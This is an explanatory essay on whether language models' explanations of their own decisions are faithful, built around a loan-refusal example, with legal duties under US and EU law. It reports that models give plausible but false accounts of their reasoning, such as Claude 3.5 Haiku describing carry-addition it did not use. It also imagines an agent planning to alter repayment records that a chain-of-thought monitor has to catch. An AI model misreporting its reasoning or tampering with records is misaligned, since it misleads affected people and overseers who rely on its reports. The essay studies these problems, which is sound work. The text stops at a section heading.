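# Can AI models explain their own decisions? How to test their explanations, and why so little research does

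## What a model's explanation of its own decision is, and when it is faithful

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Organisations can use one to answer questions, sort job candidates or assess loan applications, and the model can also write an explanation of its answer, called a self-explanation. Readers tend to ask whether a self-explanation is plausible, meaning that it sounds right. Anyone auditing the decision also needs to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the decision.

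Suppose a lender gives a model the file of a woman who wants to borrow 12,000 euros for a delivery van. The file lists her income, her debts, an eight-month gap in her employment and her address. The model recommends refusing the loan and explains that her existing repayments take up 38 percent of her income, which leaves too little room for another loan. The figure is correct, and a loan officer might have given the same reason. But the repayments may not have caused the refusal. The model might refuse most applicants from her postcode and approve people elsewhere with the same debts. In that case, the explanation would be wrong about why she was refused, even though it describes her finances correctly, and paying off a debt before she applies again might not help her.

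### How the answer and the reason come about

The model produces the decision and the explanation by the same process. It receives the file and the lender's instructions as one text and turns it into numbers. It then uses many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, for every token, which may be a whole word or part of one). The program picks a word, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again for the next word. One such step produces "Refuse". If the lender then asks for a reason, the program adds the question to the text and the model continues as before, with "Her", "existing", "repayments" and so on.

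When the explanation begins, the text already contains the file, the instructions, the word "Refuse" and the question. A competent writer could compose a good reason from these alone, just as a new employee can draft the refusal letter for a colleague's decision. The later steps can also draw on intermediate results from the earlier ones, and researchers dispute whether models can use these to report on themselves. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that they can, arguing that the model generates the explanation like any other output and has no separate information about how it reached the decision.

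Ordinary training does not force the two to agree either. In the first stage, developers adjust the model until it predicts human-written text well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust it towards responses that people rate highly. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that both stages reward explanations that resemble human ones and seem coherent to human readers. Someone rating the loan explanation sees a sensible sentence about repayments but not the computation behind "Refuse", so they cannot mark the sentence down for misreporting that computation. This argument about incentives does not prove that any particular explanation is false. A model that has learned to weigh debts roughly as loan officers do may often give the right reason, because it has also learned to write the reasons loan officers give.

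A model's written reasons can influence its answer only if they come before it. Text that comes before the answer is called a chain of thought, and many current models write long ones. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so a chain of thought is part of the input to the decision. A reason written after "Refuse" cannot influence the decision and is at best an accurate report of how the model made it. But a chain of thought may also fail to show the real reason. The postcode may have already determined the refusal before the model writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may then simply lead up to that result. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking a model to explain itself can change what it decides. An auditor who requests reasons from a system that normally gives none may therefore examine different decisions from the ones the lender's customers received.

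Besides arguments, Agarwal and colleagues count as self-explanations lists in which the model names the words that most influenced its answer, and statements of what would have changed the answer ("with repayments below 30 percent, the answer would have been yes"). These can look much like the output of methods that testers apply from outside, but those methods calculate the weight of each part of the input from measurements of the model. With LIME, testers make many altered copies of an input, record the model's output for each, and use the results to fit a simple model that gives each part of the input a weight. With SHAP, they use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and credit each part of the input with its average contribution across the possible combinations of the other parts. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the computation these methods require limits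 their use on the largest models, which is one reason simply asking the model is attractive.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. An explanation can have either property without the other, as four versions of the loan refusal show.

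| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The repayments led to the refusal, and the model writes that they did. | The model refuses applications that arrive on a Monday, a quirk of old lending records, and writes that the day was the reason. |
| Unfaithful | The postcode led to the refusal, and the model writes that the repayments are too high. | The postcode led to the refusal, and the model writes that the file contains too many commas. |

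An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it is plausible, because people then have no reason to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy and cites blood counts and hormone levels, when the prediction actually depends on the weekday of the appointment. The explanation reassures the physician, who doesn't investigate further. An explanation that cited the weekday would have been far more useful, even though it would have sounded absurd.

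Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that faithfulness always comes first. A pupil who asks for the value of 5! (5 factorial) learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from being told that the model had memorised the answer, because the pupil wants to know how to compute factorials. Faithfulness matters more to a refused loan applicant, who wants to know why this lender's system refused her.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose the applicant has paid off her car loan, so her repayments are now 24 percent of her income. The model misreads the file, counts the loan as outstanding, calculates 38 percent, and refuses her application, giving that figure as its reason. The explanation is faithful even though the decision is wrong, because the 38 percent figure did lead to the refusal. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring explanations by comparing them with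 reasons people consider correct. A credit expert checking this explanation against the true figures would reject it, even though it would let the lender find the mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg's more general objection to human judges is that people cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had not influenced any answer.

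The remaining option is to test explanations against the model's behaviour or its internals, but the definition is incomplete because nobody has a standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or of when two such processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that decide every case alike. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so two nearly identical applicants with the same outcome should receive similar reasons. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, so a tester can delete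 the supposedly decisive part of an applicant's file and expect the decision to change.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for current language models. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. A model may also give the same answer after the relevant words are removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests do not suit self-explanations. Their evidence is a strong reason to distrust any verdict based on a single pair of runs. But a tester can repeat each run, measure how much the answers vary when nothing relevant changes, and look for effects larger than that variation. Testing therefore takes more runs, but it is still possible. And as they themselves observe, if an answer stays the same after its supposed grounds are removed, that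 is a sign the explanation was unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because an explanation loses information when it simplifies the process it describes. A single counterexample is usually easy to find and is therefore a weak reason to reject a method. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking which tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough for. The lender would ask how often the model's stated reasons are faithful, and whether they are as faithful for applicants with little credit history as for everyone else.

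### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Researchers can rarely compare a model's self-explanation with the computation it describes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes one case where they could. Anthropic had built a tool that identifies internal features representing recognisable concepts and traces how some features activate others. Its researchers applied the tool to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, while it added 36 and 59.

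The researchers found that the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the total as somewhere near 92, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the 6 and the 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers saw no sign of it in the trace.

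The answer was correct, and the method in the explanation is a valid way to reach it, so no reader could have found the fault in the text. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arose in training, because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums directly and developed its own methods. On this account, the model need not have concealed anything, because it learned the two skills separately and nothing made its explanations match its methods.

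The same model also gave a faithful explanation when asked for the square root of 0.64. Its chain of thought went through the square root of 64, and the researchers found internal features for that step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. So the faithfulness of a model's explanations can vary with the task, as Jacovi and Goldberg expected of explanation methods in general.

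These are small demonstrations. Anthropic says the tool captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts, so finding no evidence of a calculation is weaker than finding evidence that none took place. A person needs some hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file is much longer. The addition example shows that a fluent, correct-sounding self-explanation can be false, but not how often this happens.

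Evidence from newer models tends to come from behaviour alone and is harder to interpret. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six frontier models guess the age of writers, told them the truth, and asked them to explain their errors. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained "stereotype" or a related word, and in some it admitted that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. The researchers report that admitting to such errors did not lead to correcting them, and conclude that the explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. That may be so, but a repeated error does not by itself show that the model misreported its cause, since a person can name a prejudice accurately and still act on it.

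### Four identical pairs of stockings

Psychologists found the same problem in people long ago. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe posing as consumer researchers in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it could have played a part.

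Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a choice often name a likely cause based on general beliefs about what makes someone prefer one thing to another, without looking inward at all. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. Students read a passage from a novel, either with or without a graphic description, and the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Those who had read the description nonetheless said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. If people who never had the experience give the same account as people who did, the account probably does not come from the experience. Under this theory, people will still give correct explanations whenever the real cause is conspicuous and is the sort of thing they expect to be a cause.

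The stocking study is less conclusive than its fame suggests, and Nisbett and Wilson raised some of the doubts themselves. They had not set out to study position, and they concede that people may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. They also suspect that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until late, in which case the order of inspection mattered and position only reflected that order. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual reading confuses the process of deciding with the causes that act on it. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the fabrics and still not know what had influenced the comparison. Much of human introspection may therefore be accurate, but that helps little in the loan case, where the applicant and the auditor want to know what influenced the decision.

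Later experiments have had mixed results. In studies of "choice blindness", summarised in *People confabulate with high confidence*, people chose the more attractive of two faces, were handed the other by sleight of hand, and then justified a choice they had not made. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several respects, inferred from the choices how each person had weighed those differences, and compared the result with what the person reported. The accuracy of the reports varied a great deal across the five studies, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

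Several writers apply the human finding to language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that models may do something structurally similar to confabulation, the sincere invention of false reasons, and argues that systems built for plausibility systematically produce ungrounded explanations. "Systematically" is too strong, given the square root of 0.64. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) more cautiously compares a chain of thought to a shopper's reasons, since both can be coherent and convincing without representing the process that produced the outcome. The human finding supports that comparison, but it can't show how often models' explanations are wrong or that they fail for the same reasons people's do, because a model's written reasoning feeds directly into its answer, while a shopper explains a choice already made.

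An investigator can also run tests on a model that can't be run on a person. A lender can submit the same loan file to the model a hundred times, changing the postcode in half of the copies, to see whether the postcode affects the decision on that file. Nisbett and Wilson could establish that position mattered across 52 people, but not whether it had decided any one person's choice, because they couldn't erase a shopper's memory and have her choose again with the stockings in another order.

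## How little the question has been studied, and why

Publication counts suggest that few studies have tested whether models' stated reasons are faithful, even though anyone with access to a model can rerun a loan file with a different postcode. However, the people who made these counts were asking other questions, and none of them counted papers on self-explanations specifically.

### Counts of safety and ethics papers

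*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract. "AI ethics" meant research on harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. "AI safety" meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The third class covered the reliability and explanation of narrow or already deployed models, and the fourth covered all other machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

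Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. They overtook ethics papers, which stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Fairness stayed near 40 percent of ethics papers throughout. Papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, grew from 19 to about 417, or from about 0.3 to 2.1 percent of all accepted papers. Their share of safety papers still fell from 55.9 to 32.5 percent, because research on attacking and constraining models grew faster.

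The category closest to the loan applicant's problem is "explanations for affected people", which was the main topic of only 31 ethics papers (0.7 percent of all ethics papers). This number doesn't measure how much research there is on self-explanations, because some of the 31 may concern other explanation methods and many relevant papers will have been sorted into other categories. Under the sorting rules, a study of how language models reason counts as safety, a study of explanations for refused applicants counts as ethics, and a study of how to explain a narrow credit-scoring model counts as neither. Roytburg and Miller (2025) had labelled some papers as explainability in an earlier count, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Silva looked up 344 of those papers and found them in all four classes, with 44.5 percent under reliability and 18 or 19 percent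 in each of the others.

Silva also found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers studied people. We can infer little from this about whether researchers have neglected the question, because automated metrics can test faithfulness too.

Because a language model did the sorting, Silva had a second model label samples of the papers. The two agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85 percent on its broad topic. They also agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side issue, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most papers passed. One of the authors then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the first model in 96. Nobody checked for papers that both models had misjudged in the same way.

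The choice of definitions matters more than these errors. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's first pass put only 27 percent in that class, mainly because the earlier count had included robustness and similar topics. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro chose a narrow definition because it matches the one AI companies use to decide which risks require action. They argue that this definition leaves out harm to Black people, and they set out in advance which results would count against their argument. They concede that their finding that research on race falls under ethics follows partly from their definitions, so they rest their case on other measures. Their argument depends little on the figures for interpretability and fairness, which is some reason to trust those figures, although a broader definition would change them too.

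The count includes only papers accepted by the main conferences, so it also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Much research on language models first appears in these places, including Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. There could therefore be more research on self-explanations than the count suggests.

### What experts rated

Expert surveys measure researchers' priorities rather than how much research gets done. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Each person rated only the areas they knew. The team dropped every area with fewer than three ratings for importance or for tractability (the prospect of quick progress). This removed all six fairness areas and all four accountability areas, including methods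 for auditing models.

Too few experts rated fairness to show whether they consider it unimportant, so the result mostly reflects who answered. O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across topics but received uneven responses, and they suspect that fairness was underrepresented because the sample included many machine learning academics. The survey's wording may also have contributed to the result. It defined importance as reducing the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than 10 billion dollars, while fairness researchers mostly study harms that are smaller in each case and more widespread, such as wrongly refused loans.

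"Explainability", whose description included measuring how accurate explanations are, did receive enough ratings, and it came 40th of the 76 areas the team could rank. Its seven raters gave it an average of 4 out of 5 for importance but only 3.4 for the chance that $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years. They seem to have thought it worthwhile but difficult, though seven people are too few to represent a field.

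### What explainability researchers test

Explainability researchers themselves complain that their field rarely tests explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 128, or 0.7 percent, reported a test with human participants.

That figure is probably too low, because Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies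 in 11 percent, which is still a small minority.

Whichever figure is right, tests on people do not establish faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that many more papers, 56 percent, claimed to test faithfulness. To get this figure, they had a language model answer questions about what each paper claimed. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them, but did not judge the quality of the tests. The most common topics were methods other than self-explanation, such as finding concepts in a model's internals or highlighting influential parts of the input. Faithfulness is thus a familiar concern in explainability research, but the figures don't show how often researchers test it in the reasons models give for their own decisions.

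The counts also miss the most recent work. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) presented *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tests self-explanations from 18 models. It cites at least nine earlier papers, all from 2023 or later, that test or measure the faithfulness of models' explanations. At the same conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues urged researchers to settle what explanations are for before inventing more methods. These papers show that some researchers do study the question. But ICML accepted more than 3,300 main-track papers in 2025, so a handful on one subject is still a very small share. The subject looks small and growing, but measuring its size would require counting the papers directly.

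### Reasons without an answer key

Several obstacles could explain why research has been slow. There is often good evidence that they exist, but much weaker evidence that they held research back.

One obstacle is that there is no record of a model's true reasons. A lender can learn whether a model predicts repayment well by waiting to see who repays, but has no comparable way to check why the model refused the woman who wanted a van. Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out that researchers lack a standard account of what a model's reasoning process is. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that only 11 percent of the explainability papers they examined formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

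They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Forty-four percent said they had struggled because they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same percentage had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

The missing answer key is a real obstacle and may well have slowed research, since machine learning researchers often compare models on collections of questions with known answers. But it cannot be the only reason the question has been studied so little, because a tester can still rerun a decision with one factor changed. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. More than half of the explainability papers also claimed some test of faithfulness despite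 lacking an answer key.

Another suggestion is that plausible explanations satisfy people, so nobody demands a test. The practitioner survey offers some support. About three quarters of respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, while almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Only 9 percent named regulatory compliance as a goal, so few were using explanations to satisfy an outside authority. Similarly, Suh and colleagues found that many researchers in the studies they reviewed had simply asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had compared their own method with an obviously bad alternative. A plausible but false explanation would do well in either case.

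But most of these practitioners had used methods that calculate the influence of each input, not self-explanations. Their satisfaction also doesn't show that anyone did less research as a result. Showing that would require evidence about decisions, such as a bank that dropped its plans for testing after its staff saw how good the explanations sounded. For now, this cause is a reasonable conjecture.

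### Tests that stop finding failures

A common kind of test tries to provoke an unfaithful explanation. Testers plant a cue in the input, such as a note in the loan file saying that a senior colleague would refuse the application. If the note changes the model's decision and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. The test only works if the note can sway the model.

Suppose testers try the note on 1,000 files. It changes an older model's decision in 300 of them, and the model's explanation mentions the note in 60 of those. That is a rate of 20 percent, and with this many cases the true rate probably lies between 16 and 25 percent. A newer model is harder to mislead, so the note changes its decision in only five files, and its explanation mentions the note in one of those. The rate is again 20 percent, but with five cases the true rate could be anywhere from about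 4 to 62 percent.

The newer model has improved in that an irrelevant note no longer sways it. But the test now provides almost no evidence about its explanations. The applicant's postcode might still influence the model as much as before, and the explanations might still omit it. An auditor who saw only that the number of failures found by the test had fallen from 240 to four could wrongly conclude that the explanations had become more faithful.

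Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They argue that it also affects tests that look for mistakes in a model's written reasoning, because better models make fewer of them. As evidence that developers lack good tests, they quote the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's testing in which Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

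This is strong evidence that a leading developer had no test it considered adequate at the time. The quoted sentence gives no reason for the lack, and we cannot infer from it what Anthropic can test now that newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the failures will "inevitably" disappear, because testers can look for subtler cues that still work on newer models, or for influences that nobody planted.

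The problem arises only once models are good enough to resist the cues, so it also can't explain why researchers paid little attention to the question before then. It may even have encouraged new work, since Mayne and colleagues designed their test partly to avoid it.

### Two communities with different tools

Safety and ethics researchers often work apart. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They report that 83 percent of collaborations were within one of the two groups. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

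Other figures in the same study suggest a less sharp division. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had published work that matched keywords for both safety and ethics. This somewhat exaggerates the overlap, because one paper with a keyword from each list was enough to put an author in the mixed group. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the groups depends on very few people, since the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the groups. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few people in any network of co-authors have a great many collaborators.

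The two groups also study overlapping subjects. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 safety papers found by November 2023, many of which deal with practical problems in existing systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that dividing the field into near-term problems and existential threats may oversimplify it.

The methods each group uses give a better reason to think the separation matters. Silva recorded the methods used in every safety and ethics paper, and a paper could count under several categories.

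| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

An audit of the lender's explanations could draw on both ethics and safety research. Auditors have to know which applicants the system refuses and what they are told, and may have to look inside the model to see whether the postcode affected the result. Ethics researchers more often know about the applicants, while safety researchers far more often know how to examine the model. Only 2 percent of the interpretability papers mentioned harm to people in their abstracts. Roytburg and Miller recommend using interpretability methods from safety research in the audits that ethics researchers call for.

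So self-explanations may have been neglected because they belonged clearly to neither safety nor ethics researchers, but the counts are not enough to confirm this. As a counterexample, Jacovi and Goldberg set out the problem of faithfulness for the language-processing field in 2020, and their work did not depend on cooperation between the two groups.

### Monitoring for misconduct and explaining a decision

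Safety researchers also read models' written reasoning, but often to catch misconduct. For example, the lender might use an AI agent, a model that can operate software, to process loan files overnight. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads the agent's chain of thought for warning signs, such as a plan to alter the repayment records. The monitor succeeds if the text reveals the plan in time for someone to stop it, even if the text leaves out some of what influenced each loan decision.

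The woman who wants a van needs the real reason for her refusal. Her file contains no plan to deceive anyone, only a discussion of repayments that ends in a refusal, so the monitor would find nothing wrong with it. If her postcode had caused the refusal, the monitor would have worked as intended and she would still receive a false reason. A chain of thought might also reveal a plan to alter records, which is enough for the monitor to catch it, and still be wrong about why the agent formed that plan.

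The two tasks also differ in which mistakes are acceptable. A reviewer loses some time if a monitor raises a false alarm on one file in fifty, but if one explanation in fifty is false, the applicants who receive them may spend months paying off debts that had nothing to do with their refusals. A monitor may also get many chances to notice a plan that takes many steps, whereas an explanation has to be right about the one decision it describes.

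In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, evaluating deception and related behaviour ranked third and monitoring AI agents ranked fourth, both far above explainability. This supports the idea that safety researchers prefer to look for misconduct, although only four people rated the importance of evaluating deception and nine rated that of monitoring. The same preference does not appear in published papers. Silva found 18 safety papers mainly about monitoring and 14 about scheming and deception, together about as many as the 31 ethics papers on explanations for affected people. Conference papers don't cover all of this work, however, because developers also describe it in their own reports. For example, OpenAI reported in 2026 that reading models' reasoning to catch misconduct had become less reliable.

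It is therefore uncertain whether monitoring has drawn effort away from explanation. Interest in monitoring may also have led some researchers to study explanation, because a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is of little use if the text leaves out what the model is doing. Mayne and colleagues give this as a reason for studying faithfulness.

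## Setting up the audit: what must be explained, what the auditor may see, and whom to trust

Before testing an explanation, an auditor needs to know what it must achieve. At a minimum, it must satisfy the legal rights of a refused applicant, which differ between the United States and the European Union. The auditor also needs to find out how much of the system they can inspect, and decide how far to rely on explanations the lender supplies.

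### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a federal law against discrimination in lending. Under the act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The statement must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

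The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to requiring faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. If the postcode led to the refusal of the van loan, a letter about repayments would break the rule, even though the 38 percent figure is correct.

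The commentary also describes how to find the reasons for a decision made by a traditional scoring system, which gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. If she earned 10 points for her repayments against an average of 30, and 20 for her employment against an average of 25, repayments come first. The lender calculates the reasons from the same numbers that produced the decision. A language model has no such table of points, and the commentary gives no equivalent procedure for language models.

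The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once explicitly applied these rules to AI. In announcing Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) told lenders to give specific and accurate explanations even when they rely on complex algorithms. The following year, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders may not rely on the reasons listed on Regulation B's sample forms when these do not accurately identify why they refused credit. One of the listed reasons is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which a lender could easily have ticked for the woman who wanted a van.

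The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. But circulars only interpret the law, so the duty to give specific principal reasons remains in Regulation B. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a note by the law firm Venable, adds that state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue to shape what regulators and courts expect. An auditor should cite the regulation and its commentary, and mention the circulars only as history.

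These rules don't stop a lender from using a model's self-explanation as a draft of the required statement. But the lender is still responsible for the statement's accuracy, and the rules don't prescribe a test for checking it.

### The right to information under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a lender makes such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision.

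The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered much of that question in February 2025. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, and the court enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice. The CJEU ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The description must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough.

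A self-explanation that gives a plausible account of how lenders usually assess repayments would not satisfy the words "actually applied" if this lender's system had relied on the postcode. The court also suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An auditor can check such a statement directly. If the model writes that it would have approved the loan with repayments below 30 percent of income, the auditor can submit the same file with repayments changed to 29 percent.

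The CJEU listed verifying the accuracy of the information among the subjects of the case but did not prescribe a method. Under its ruling, a company that claims its information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official examiner may therefore see material that the applicant cannot.

A model's self-explanation could supply part of the required information, but it describes at most what the model did. An account of "the procedure" would also have to include any fixed cut-offs, checks against outside databases or rules for overriding the model that the lender uses.

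Article 22 may also apply when a person signs the refusal. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An auditor should therefore find out how often loan officers depart from the model's recommendation. These rules may change. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil society groups, reports that the European Commission has proposed reopening the GDPR as well.

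### Article 86 of the AI Act and the 2026 postponement

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job candidates. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

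This wording is less strict about faithfulness than the CJEU's reading of the GDPR. The lender might answer that the model recommended refusal, that an officer followed the recommendation, and that the main element was the level of repayments. Article 86 does not expressly require the lender to show that repayments influenced the model, although a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. A self-explanation might supply the main elements, but only the lender can describe the model's role. The article prescribes no test either, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

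The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. As worded, the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the general starting date remained 2 August 2026. For the uses in Annex III, the Omnibus delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in a later chapter.

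The postponed sections, however, include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A lender could argue that no credit system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list is already law. The stated purpose of the delay favours the applicant. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities, but a lender needs no technical standard to tell someone why it refused her. Because the wording allows both readings, an auditor should treat Article 86 as a right that probably applies, though this is not settled.

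Another rule, which could matter for longer, exempts systems already in use before the new date from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. EDRi objects that this gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline. It is uncertain whether the exemption also covers Article 86. If it does, an applicant's right to an explanation could depend on when the lender first used the system and whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

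| Law | What the applicant should learn | Could the model's own account serve? | Prescribed test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons, matching the factors actually considered or scored | Yes, if it is accurate and complete | None for language models |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In part, because the procedure includes more than the model | None |
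| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In part, because the lender must describe the system's role | None |

### Auditing one decision or a pattern

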